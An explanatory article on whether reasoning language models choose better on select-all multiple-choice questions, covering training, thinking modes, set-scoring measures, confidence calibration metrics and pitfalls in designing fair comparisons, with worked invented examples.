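# Do reasoning models choose answers better? Extra inference computation, the number of options selected, exact match and calibration

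## Reasoning models, general-purpose models and select-all questions

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long deliberation before it gives a final answer. OpenAI popularized the type in September 2024 with o1, and by 2026 most new language models worked this way at least some of the time. The extra writing takes more time and money. It clearly helps on competition mathematics and hard programming problems, but it is less settled whether it also makes a model better at choosing among listed options, especially when several are correct and the model has to find all of them.

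### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in the text so far and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

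Inference computation is the work a model does while answering a question, as opposed to the work of training. Researchers usually measure it in generated tokens or number of samples. There are two main ways to increase it without changing the model. The model can write more tokens before it answers, or it can answer the question several times, after which a rule such as a majority vote combines the answers.

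On a multiple-choice question, a model that replies at once has to produce its letter from the question alone, while a model that first writes five hundred tokens produces its letter from the question plus those tokens. The right letter becomes easy to predict if the tokens contain a sound derivation, but any confident mistake in them also becomes part of the input.

### What training adds

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), published in January 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes in detail how to train a reasoning model. The researchers began with a base model, which had learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. They put each training question into a template that asks for reasoning and then an answer, and had the model write 16 attempts. A program checked mathematics answers against known results and tested code with a compiler and test cases. An attempt received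 reward for a correct answer and for placing its reasoning between the right markers, but not for the content of the reasoning. The training algorithm then compared each attempt's reward with the average for its group of 16 and adjusted the model to make the better attempts more likely.

DeepSeek trained its first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without showing it how to deliberate or telling it how long to continue. Over 10,400 training steps, its replies grew longer and came to include checks, reversals and alternative approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its replies were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same deliberation, so the company added example conversations and further rounds of training for the released model, DeepSeek-R1. The central method is usually called reinforcement learning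 with verifiable rewards, and most current models have gone through some form of it, according to Raschka's 2026 explainer, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*.

A typical competition problem has one answer, so this recipe gives a model a great deal of practice at reaching a single checkable result but no direct practice at judging how many items on a list qualify. It also gives no direct practice at judging how sure to be about them, because a wrong answer receives the same penalty whether the model hedged or sounded certain. Models might still develop these skills as a by-product of learning to check their work, but that has to be measured, because success in mathematics does not establish it.

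### Prompting for steps is something else

A general-purpose model is a chat or instruction-tuned model that answers without a trained deliberation phase. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026), a paper on sending queries to different models, uses the term this way for DeepSeek-V3, which it contrasts with a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that always deliberates before answering.

Such a model can still show its working if a user asks it to "think step by step" (chain-of-thought prompting). The output may look like a reasoning model's, but the prompt changes only the input, whereas reinforcement training changes the model itself and so what it tends to do when an attempt goes wrong.

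Prompting alone, by asking a model to reason step by step, has had mixed results on multiple-choice questions. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, a review of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, models scored almost the same with and without step-by-step reasoning unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each question 25 times per prompt. The step-by-step prompt raised the average score of the general-purpose models by between 4.4% (not statistically significant) and 13.5% compared with an instruction to answer directly. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, gained about 3%, a third reasoning model lost 3.3%, and all three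 took 20% to 80% longer. Such small changes in score would be expected if the reasoning models already reasoned step by step without being asked.

In the same experiment, many of the general-purpose models wrote a short explanation before answering when they weren't told whether to explain. A "non-reasoning" baseline may therefore reason a little by default, and a researcher who forbids explanations may be testing something weaker than the model people use.

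### Reasoning as a setting

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were separate products, and R1 wrote at length even in reply to simple prompts. Later developers built single models that can either reason first or answer directly. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training stage that mixes examples containing reasoning with examples in which the reasoning section is empty. Each prompt includes a flag that matches the type of example, so that users can choose whether the model reasons before answering.

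A thinking mode is a setting that turns a model's deliberation phase on or off, or sets its length. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms: an on/off switch, a few levels of effort, and a numerical limit on tokens. The effort levels depend on training as well as the prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has one mode without deliberation and two with it, and its developers used a different length penalty for each mode during reinforcement learning. Raschka points out that pasting the instruction for its highest mode into another model's prompt would not have the same effect.

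By late 2026 the setting was common, but it varied widely between models. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) counted an official thinking mode in 13 of the 21 open models it tested, all of which handle images as well as text. OpenAI's developer guide lists effort levels from "none" to "max", with a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per reply, but "none" is unavailable for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, users can switch thinking off in Claude Haiku 5.5 at all but the two highest effort levels, but cannot switch it off in Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. Outside researchers can therefore no longer make a clean comparison of some of the strongest models with thinking on and off.

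Whether thinking is "on" or "off" does not always show how much inference computation a model uses. According to Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* documentation, a Claude model at low effort skips thinking on simple tasks, so it may answer an easy question directly even with thinking on. Models can also write long replies with thinking off. Ning and colleagues found that turning thinking off in Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, cut its average reply by about two thirds, from 16,400 tokens to about 5,500, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and code. In Seed-OSS-36B, the same change cut replies by about 93%, from 13,500 tokens to 915.

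### Ranking the options and knowing where to stop

Most multiple-choice tests have one correct option per question. Suppose a model must pick the mammal from bat, penguin, shark and trout. It only needs to rate bat as more plausible than the other three, no matter how plausible it rates penguin.

A select-all question is a multiple-choice question on which more than one option may be correct and the answerer must choose all the correct ones. For example, a question might ask for every mammal among dolphin, bat, platypus, penguin, shark and trout. The gold set, meaning the options that the answer key marks as correct, is dolphin, bat and platypus. A model that ranks the six animals in the order listed has put every mammal above every non-mammal, but it can still fail. If it stops after bat, it has under-selected, and if it continues to penguin, it has over-selected. It achieves an exact match,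 in which the selected set equals the gold set, only if it stops after platypus.

Many real tasks require selecting every option that applies. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a moderator who must tag one post as both a threat and hate speech.

Ranking options correctly does not ensure stopping at the right point, as an experiment with decision models shows. These models write no text and return only a probability for each option, with the probabilities adding up to one. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) gave three of them lists of software tools, text passages and articles of human-rights law. On lists with several correct options, the models ranked every correct option above every wrong one 52% to 85% of the time, depending on model and dataset. Munot then selected all options above a cutoff, using the correct answers to choose the cutoff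 so that the method had its best chance. It recovered the exact set on only 34% to 64% of the lists.

One of Munot's questions asks which of two tennis players is older. The model needs two passages, one for each birth date, but all three models gave the first a probability above 0.90 and the second less than 0.10. Part of the problem is that correct options compete with each other when their probabilities must add up to one. Competition can't be the whole problem, though, because when he removed it by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option, the best cutoff did worse in eight of nine comparisons. The experiment shows that a good ranking is not enough to select the right options, but it doesn't show whether deliberation would help, since these models do not deliberate.

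Models that answer in text name their choices one after another, so they face another form of the stopping problem. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) examined the probabilities inside Llama 3 models, which have no trained deliberation phase, as they attached labels such as emotions to short texts. At each step, the larger and more heavily trained versions put nearly all the probability on a single label, and the probabilities looked much the same whether the model was about to stop or name another label. The models gave several labels more often when more of the ten worked examples in the prompt had several labels. They seem to have been imitating the format of the examples more than judging each text, although these models are now old and many of the tasks were subjective.

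Simply allowing models to select more than one answer can lower their scores. One task in *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) is to pick the more plausible explanation linking two observations. The models averaged 84.5% when they had to choose a single explanation and 75.0% exact match when they could choose more than one.

### Two senses of calibration

"Calibration" can refer to the number of options a model selects or to its confidence. In the first sense, a model is well calibrated if it has no count bias, which is a systematic tendency to select too few or too many options. The second sense is standard in machine learning. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines perfect calibration as a match between the confidence a model gives and the actual chance that its answer is correct, so 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence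 should be right. "Answer-selection calibration" means having both properties.

Neither implies the other. Suppose two models answer 100 select-all questions with three correct options each, and both select exactly the correct options on 30 of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| On the other 70 questions | selects two correct options and stops | selects two correct options and one wrong one |
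| Average number selected | 2.3 | 3 |
| Confidence stated for every set | 30% | 90% |
| Sets exactly right | 30% | 30% |

Model A's confidence is perfectly calibrated, since it gives each set a 30% chance of being right and 30% of them are, but it has a strong bias towards selecting too few options. Model B always selects the right number but is wildly overconfident. Their exact-match scores are the same, but Model A needs to select slightly more options, while Model B needs to choose options more accurately or report lower confidence.

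Deliberation may help reasoning models by letting them check each option in turn before they commit to any, and *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) attributes better-calibrated confidence to this sort of exploring and backtracking. But deliberation may also make a model too sure of its answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found, in models that read images as well as text, that a chain of reasoning which builds towards one conclusion raises confidence in it even when it is wrong. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for both views. The small reasoning models it studied corrected themselves far more often than comparable general-purpose models but were no better at matching their certainty to the strength of their reasoning.

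## Scoring a selected set of answers

Researchers use several scores to distinguish under-selection, over-selection and a wrong choice of options. Most need only three counts per question: s, the number of options the model selected; g, the number of options in the gold set; and h, the number of selected options that are correct (hits).

| Measure | On one question | Over the whole test |
|---|---|---|
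| Exact match | 1 if h = s = g, otherwise 0 | share of questions scoring 1 |
| Precision | h / s | average |
| Recall | h / g | average |
| Jaccard index | h / (s + g − h) | average |
| Count difference | s − g | average |
| Absolute count difference | s − g without its sign | average |
| Count accuracy | 1 if s = g, otherwise 0 | share of questions scoring 1 |

Precision is the share of the selected options that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct options that the model selected. The Jaccard index is the number of correct options the model selected divided by the number of options that are selected, correct or both. If a model selects nothing, precision is 0/0 and the researcher has to pick a convention.

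Xu and colleagues report all seven measures for SATA-BENCH. One passage in their appendix describes count accuracy as the share of answers with "the exact same options" as the key, which would make it identical to exact match. But count accuracy is higher than exact match for every model in their results, which fits the definition in the table.

### Five invented questions

Suppose a model answers five questions that each have six options, A to F. The last column gives the probability the model assigns to its whole set of selected options being right.

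| Question | Gold set | Selected set | Precision | Recall | Jaccard | s − g | Exact match | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | A, B, C | A | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −2 | 0 | 60% |
| 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C, D, E | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | +2 | 0 | 60% |
| 4 | A, B | A, C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 5 | B, D, E | B, D | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −1 | 0 | 60% |
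| Average | | | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.2 | 20% | 72% |

The absolute count difference is (0 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 1.0. Count accuracy is 40%, because the model selected the right number of options on questions 1 and 4.

Exact match gives question 5, where the model left out one option, the same zero it would give a set with no correct options. In *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers*, Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013) criticize exact match for this and consider it too strict when there are many options. Precision is perfect on question 2 even though the model missed two of the three correct options. Recall ignores wrong additions, so a model could get perfect recall on every question by selecting everything. The Jaccard index penalizes both omissions and wrong additions but doesn't distinguish them, so questions 2 and 4 both get 0.33.

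Positive and negative count differences can cancel out when averaged. Questions 2 and 3 each had three correct options, but the model selected one option on question 2 and five on question 3. Its average count difference over those two questions is 0, a perfect score, even though its average absolute count difference is 2 and its count accuracy is 0. None of the three measures depends on which options the model chose, so it gets a perfect score on question 4 just by selecting the right number of options.

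Comparing precision with recall can indicate count bias. On a single question with at least one hit, precision divided by recall equals g / s, so precision is higher than recall exactly when the model selected too few options. For averages, this is only a rule of thumb. Across questions 2 and 3, average precision is 0.80 and average recall is 0.67, even though the model selected the right number of options on average.

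Results from a real test show why exact match needs company. Huang, Lin and Lin (2026), in *TCMQA*, tested 29 models on licensing-exam questions in traditional Chinese medicine. Of these questions, 2,386 had more than one correct option out of five, with 3.50 correct on average. Each model had only 16 tokens for its reply, so none could deliberate at length. These are four of the results on the multi-answer questions:

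| Model | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Options selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 50.3% | 92.5% | 86.9% | 3.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 85.3% | 93.2% | 3.84 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.1% | 74.2% | 77.2% | 3.61 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4.9% | 81.3% | 42.2% | 1.84 |

The top two models are fairly close on exact match, but one tends to select too few options and the other too many. Qwen3.5-2B almost never gets a whole set right, although about four fifths of the options it selects are correct. OLMo-2-13B is harder to diagnose because its average number of selections is nearly right. It may usually pick the right number of options but the wrong ones, or it may pick too many on some questions and too few on others. Count accuracy would help distinguish these two cases, but Huang and colleagues don't report it.

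### Right size, right set

A selected set can match the gold set only if it has the same number of options, so exact match can't exceed count accuracy. Dividing exact match by count accuracy therefore gives the share of sets with the correct number of options that match the gold set. In the invented test, this is 20% / 40%, or one half.

The ratio is useful for comparing models with the same exact match. Suppose two models both score 20%. If the first has a count accuracy of 25%, its ratio is 80%, so it rarely selects the right number of options, but when it does, it usually has the right ones. If the second has a count accuracy of 80%, its ratio is 25%, and its main problem is choosing between options. The first model would not necessarily score 80% if someone told it how many options to select, because the questions on which it already gets the number right may be the easy ones.

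### Exact match on longer lists

Exact match also depends heavily on the length of the list. To get a set exactly right, a model has to judge every option correctly, including the ones it should leave out. If it judges each option correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n options right with probability pⁿ. At 90% accuracy per option, the chance of an exact match is 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% for a list of four and 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21% for a list of fifteen. To reach 66% on the longer list, the model would need about 97% accuracy per option.

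Errors on different options are unlikely to be independent. A model that misreads a question may get several options wrong at once. For a given accuracy per option, this concentrates the errors in fewer questions and raises exact match. With 90% accuracy on every option, exact match on four options can range from 60%, if no question has more than one error, to 90%, if every question with an error has all four options wrong. With fifteen options, the range is 0% to 90%. So lower exact match on a test with longer lists doesn't by itself mean that a model understood the material less well.

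### How the scoring rule changes the best answer

The scoring rule also affects which options a model should select. Suppose a model correctly assigns probability 1 to option A being correct and 0 to every other option except B, to which it assigns probability q. By the model's estimate, the gold set is then A and B with probability q, and A alone with probability 1 − q.

Under exact match, selecting both options scores q on average and selecting only A scores 1 − q, so adding B raises the average score when q is above 1/2.

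A partial-credit rule could give 1 point for the full gold set, half a point for a correct but incomplete set, and nothing for a set that contains any wrong option. *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this rule for a competition on finding the causes of news events. Selecting both options still scores q on average, but selecting only A now scores 1 when B is wrong and 0.5 when B is correct, for an average of (1 − q) + 0.5q = 1 − q/2. Adding B raises the average score only if q > 1 − q/2, which means q > 2/3. More generally, if an incomplete set earns a credit of c, the threshold is 1 / (2 − c), so higher partial credit gives a model more reason to leave out doubtful options.

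The effect grows when several options are doubtful. Suppose A is certainly correct, and B and C are each independently correct with probability 0.7.

| Selected set | Expected score, exact match | Expected score, partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.545 |
| A, B | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| A, B, C | 0.49 | 0.490 |

With the same beliefs, the model does best by selecting all three options under exact match and only A under partial credit. Partial credit favors A alone even though B and C are each above the 2/3 threshold that applies when only one option is in doubt.

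Selecting few options can therefore be sensible, and a negative count difference doesn't prove that a model misestimates how many options are correct. This reasoning applies only if the prompt or training gave the model information about the scoring rule. On a test scored by exact match, leaving out options that are more likely right than wrong generally only lowers the score.

The best answer can change even more when options depend on each other. *Estimating Multi-label Accuracy using Labelset Distributions* (Park and Read, 2022) gives an example with three options, here called A, B and C. The gold set is C alone with probability 1/3, A alone with probability 1/4, B alone with probability 1/4, and A and B together with probability 1/6.

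- Under exact match, the best choice is C, the likeliest single set.
- Under the Jaccard index, the best choice is A and B. It is exactly right only one time in six, but it overlaps with the gold set two times in three.
- If the score is the share of options classified correctly, the best choice is to select nothing, since each option is more likely to be wrong than right. Yet the empty set is never the correct answer.

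In this example, a model can't find the best set for exact match by evaluating each option separately. It has to account for which options tend to be correct together.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

To judge whether a model is as confident as it should be, researchers need a number for its confidence. They have three main ways to get one.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. The model writes "80%" next to its answer, which works even when outsiders can't see its internal probabilities. But models tend to use only a few numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per mathematics question from three small models, and fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below 50%. The wording of the request also matters. Michael, BenShushan and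 colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked for a probability for every option and rescaled the numbers when they didn't add up to one. That makes sense when exactly one option is correct, but on a select-all question, raising the probability of one correct option would lower the others, as happened in Munot's experiment.

The second source is token probability. When a model is about to write the letter of its answer, software can read the probability of each letter and divide it by the total for all the valid letters. For an answer of several tokens, researchers multiply the token probabilities together, often with an adjustment for length. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, which also depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only that text,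 using five open models and four datasets. The average token probability was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether the token probability or the model's stated confidence was better calibrated. The problem may be worse for reasoning models, because their final letter follows a long argument for that letter.

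The third source is agreement among samples. A researcher asks the same question several times and uses the share of replies that give the most common answer as the confidence. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes a lot of computation for reasoning models because every sample includes a full deliberation. With ten samples, confidence can also only move in steps of 10 percentage points.

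When an answer is a set of options, samples can largely agree on each option without agreeing on the whole set. Suppose ten samples give A and B three times, A and C three times, B and C three times, and all three options once. Each option appears in seven samples, so a separate vote on each option selects A, B and C, even though only one sample gave that set. The researcher could report 70% confidence in each option or 10% in the whole set. Similarly, a model that says it is 90% sure of its decision on each of six options should be only about 53% sure of the whole set if its errors are independent.

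*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared the three sources on single-answer questions, using 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Token probability was the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, and stated numbers were the worst. This order may not hold for select-all questions or for large reasoning models, which the study didn't test.

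### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with accuracy in groups. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. In the invented test, the model gave 90% confidence to two sets and got one right, a gap of 40 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. It gave 60% confidence to three sets and got none right, a gap of 60 points. The ECE is 2/5 × 0.40 + 3/5 × 0.60 = 0.52, which is very poor calibration.

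The Brier score skips the bins. It takes the difference between each confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages the squares:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (c − y)²

For the five questions, this gives (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.81 + 0.36) / 5 = 0.38. Lower is better for both measures. For a select-all question, the outcome could be whether the model's answer was an exact match, as here, or whether the model was right about a single option, as long as the confidence refers to the same outcome.

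ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins. For example, a right answer with 60% confidence and a wrong answer with 100% confidence give an ECE of 0.70 if they are in separate bins. If they share a bin, their average confidence is 80% and their accuracy is 50%, so the ECE is 0.30.

ECE also doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough, so Michael and colleagues report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. As with the count difference, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Across all their tests, models were overconfident overall, with 88% average confidence and 79% accuracy, but they were generally overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test and underconfident on science trivia.

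### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Model A in the earlier example was perfectly calibrated, but it gave every set the same confidence, so someone who wanted to check only the doubtful answers couldn't use the confidence scores to find them.

Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and its usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half a win. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

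The invented model gave one right answer, with 90% confidence. This is higher than its confidence in three of the four wrong answers and equal to its confidence in the other, so its AUROC, counting the tie as half, is 3.5 / 4 = 0.875. The table compares the model's original confidence with two alternatives for the same five answers.

| Confidence on questions 1 to 5 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
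| 90%, 60%, 60%, 90%, 60% | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.875 |
| 20% on every question | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 50%, 0%, 0%, 50%, 0% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.875 |

The original figures discriminate well but are far too high. Giving every answer 20% fixes the calibration and destroys the discrimination, and the Brier score still improves. The last row keeps the original order and corrects only the scale, which is the best of both. ECE alone can't distinguish the last two rows, and AUROC alone can't distinguish the first from the last. (I.e. both are needed, or at least ECE alongside AUROC.)

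This also happens in real models. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalized badly calibrated confidence. Its ECE fell during training, but its AUROC did not improve. The model had mostly shifted its confidence among a few frequently used values, and its confidence did not get better at separating correct answers from errors.

Combining different sources of confidence can make errors easier to pick out. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. With two samples per mathematics question, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, agreement between the samples had 0.71, and a simple average of the two had 0.84. The higher AUROC doesn't mean that an average of 80% corresponds to an 80% chance of being right.

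Outside researchers have to do most of this measuring. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but no report included calibration.

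## Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose a reasoning model gets 45% exact match on a select-all test and a general-purpose model gets 40%. The five-point gap may come from the extra reasoning, but it may also come from other differences between the models or in how researchers tested them.

### Three designs

The weakest design compares models labeled as reasoning models with other models labeled as general-purpose. The models usually differ in developer, size, training data and release date, and a newer model would probably score higher even without training to reason. Choosing closely related models removes some of these differences. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been taught to reason using DeepSeek-R1's output with a general-purpose Qwen model of the same architecture. Because the two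 models are the same size, size can't explain a gap in their scores, though differences in training data still could.

A stronger design runs one model with thinking on and off, which holds size, training data and release date constant. Ma and colleagues also used this design, turning thinking off by filling in the thinking section with a statement that the thinking was over. Other parts of the setup may still change along with the thinking. In *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret "some" and "or", the thinking switch and the effort levels also changed the prompt template or the system prompt.

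A model with thinking off also differs from a model that never learned to deliberate. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 33 models on easy and hard questions. With thinking off, Qwen3 models did worse on easy numerical questions than the previous Qwen generation, which had no thinking mode. The researchers suspect that adding the thinking mode weakened direct answering. If so, part of the measured benefit of switching thinking on only makes up for that loss.

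The strongest design runs one model at several thinking budgets, such as 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, with the same prompt each time. If exact match rises steadily with the budget, deliberation is the likely cause. *Entertain, then Cancel* bases its claims about the effect of longer thinking only on this kind of comparison. Such comparisons still need care. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), one condition cut off the whole reply at 512 tokens, while another ended the thinking at 512 tokens and then allowed 1,500 for the answer. Far more replies in the second condition contained a readable answer, but its total allowance was also four times as large, so the difference can't be attributed to the forced stop alone.

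Comparing one model's short replies with its long ones doesn't show how a larger reasoning budget affects accuracy. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 12,000 Turkish multiple-choice questions. The model got 96.2% right when it answered directly and 64.1% when it reasoned first. But the model itself determined when to reason, presumably more often on hard questions, so the gap doesn't mean reasoning lowered its accuracy.

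The choice of questions can also determine the result in advance. On the easy questions in OptimalThinkingBench, Qwen3-8B scored 98.1% with thinking and 95.9% without. On the hard reasoning tasks, it scored 47.7% with thinking and 14.0% without. But OptimalThinkingBench includes a hard task only if a small model with thinking beat a much larger one without it. This is a sensible way to test whether models think when they need to, but it can't show how often thinking helps on questions that weren't selected this way.

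### Reasoning in the control group

All three designs need a condition with little or no reasoning, which is surprisingly hard to create. Sometimes the researchers' own prompt is the obstacle. Asking every model to explain its steps may lead a general-purpose model to write a few hundred tokens of reasoning that it would otherwise have skipped, even though the prompt appears to treat all models equally. Reasoning models change much less. Aggarwal and colleagues found that such a prompt made Qwen3's thinking only about 10% longer on easy questions. An experiment with this kind of prompt therefore compares trained deliberation with prompted reasoning, instead of with little or no reasoning.

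Asking for the answer alone often fails as well. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave 29 open models questions in mathematics, logic and language under three conditions:

- The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.
- The prompt asked for the final answer only, without any working (the requested answer).
- The researchers wrote the opening of the answer themselves and let the model add at most 16 tokens, which left no room to reason (the forced answer).

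When the prompt asked for only the answer, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of the questions in each of two mathematics tests and 32% in a test of logic and language. Depending on the test, 44% to 68% of these long answers included reasoning (a real step towards the solution), compared with at most 1% of the short ones.

This unrequested reasoning can hide most of the benefit a study is trying to measure. Ariel and colleagues also tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its thinking mode off. On 398 competition mathematics questions, step-by-step reasoning raised its score by 16.0 points over forced answers but only 2.7 points over requested ones. When answers were only requested, the model still wrote long ones for 79% of the questions. If those answers already had the full benefit of reasoning, only the other 21% could gain, and the expected improvement would be 0.21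 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the observed 2.7.

The distortion also differs between models. In about one in five pairs of models, changing from requested to forced answers reversed which model gained more from reasoning. Among eight models whose thinking can be turned on or off, it reversed 11 of 28 pairs. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that the researchers reviewed, the control was free to reason.

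Multiple-choice questions reduce the problem but don't remove it. Bayram asked the models for one letter and no explanation, and set GPT-6 Astra to low reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra still reasoned on 46.1% of the questions, and three quarters of the tokens it generated were reasoning. Four open models with thinking off averaged between 1.0 and 1.2 tokens per question, so the same request produced very different amounts of inference computation.

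Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found visible reasoning in 45.6% of multiple-choice replies from six models with thinking off or at its lowest setting. A stricter instruction to answer without any reasoning cut this to 5.4%, with only modest changes in accuracy. On open-ended questions, the same instruction cut visible reasoning only from 99.7% to 62.0%, and average accuracy fell by about 15 points.

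When Lei and colleagues forced the answer by writing the opening words of the reply for four of the models, multiple-choice accuracy fell from 77.7% to 59.9%. The drop may come partly from lost reasoning and partly from the unfamiliar way of starting a reply. Neither requesting an answer nor forcing one is a perfect control, so a good study reports which method it used and how long the replies were.

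The question format can also affect how much a model reasons with thinking off. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers as yes-or-no questions about a proposed answer, and Qwen3-32B's rate of visible reasoning with thinking off fell from 87% to 37%. None of these studies used select-all questions, but a researcher can present those either as one list or as a separate yes-or-no question for each option. The thinking-off control would probably reason less in the yes-or-no version, which could make deliberation look more useful there.

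### Token limits and missing answers

A token limit that is generous for direct answers can cut off a reasoning model before it reaches its answer. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, gave Qwen3-8B 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems with a limit of 512 tokens. It scored 93.1% with thinking off and 56.9% with thinking on. With thinking on, only 37.4% of the replies finished in time. Of those, 99.0% were right, compared with 31.8% of the unfinished replies, from which software tried to recover an answer. These figures account for the whole score:

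0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

The problems the model deliberated on only briefly were probably easier, so it wouldn't necessarily get 99.0% on everything with a higher token limit. But thinking mode caught up once the limit reached 2,048 tokens. The 512-token result is useful to someone who has to run the model under that limit, but it is almost worthless as a measure of whether deliberation improves answers.

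*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends counting how many replies hit the token limit before trusting a score. Bayram's pilot test shows why. It compared ten models on 100 questions, with a limit of 4,096 tokens with thinking on and 2,048 with it off. Even with the higher limit, Qwen3.5-2B ran out of tokens on 80 questions. Its scores were nearly the same with thinking (15%) and without (16%), but with thinking on it gave a readable answer to only 20 questions, and 15 of those answers were right.

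Under a fixed token limit, a reasoning model could lose more answers on select-all questions simply because they tend to have long lists of options and thinking grows with the number of options. Aggarwal and colleagues added irrelevant options to easy questions with one correct answer. Averaged over five Qwen3 models, thinking grew almost linearly, by about 42 tokens per option. At that rate, going from four options to twelve would add about 340 tokens even when the extra options are obviously wrong, and plausible options may well add more.

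Missing answers can also look like under-selection. If the scoring software records a missing answer as an empty set, a question with three correct options gets a count difference of −3. Suppose every question has three correct options, and a model always selects three when it finishes but runs out of tokens on 10% of the questions. Its average count difference is −0.3, although it has no tendency to select too few.

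Even when a reply is complete, software has to identify which options the model selected. A program that collects every option letter in the text would include options that the model considered and rejected, so a reasoning model would seem to select too many. A program that accepts only one format can be too strict. In 31,129 of 38,251 replies on one test, a large Qwen model in the experiments by Ariel and colleagues gave a bare answer without the box that the prompt required. A program can also be too lenient. An older scoring program that Bayram checked raised measured accuracy by an average of 5.6 points across 22 models, partly because it could replace a wrong letter with the correct option.

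### How large a gap has to be

A test contains only a sample of the questions that researchers could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a share p of n independent questions:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. For a model with 40% exact match on 1,604 questions, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,604), or 1.22 percentage points, so the margin is 2.4 points. The gap between two models includes the sampling error in both scores, so its margin is larger by a factor of √2, or about 3.4 points, and a one-point lead could easily be due to chance.

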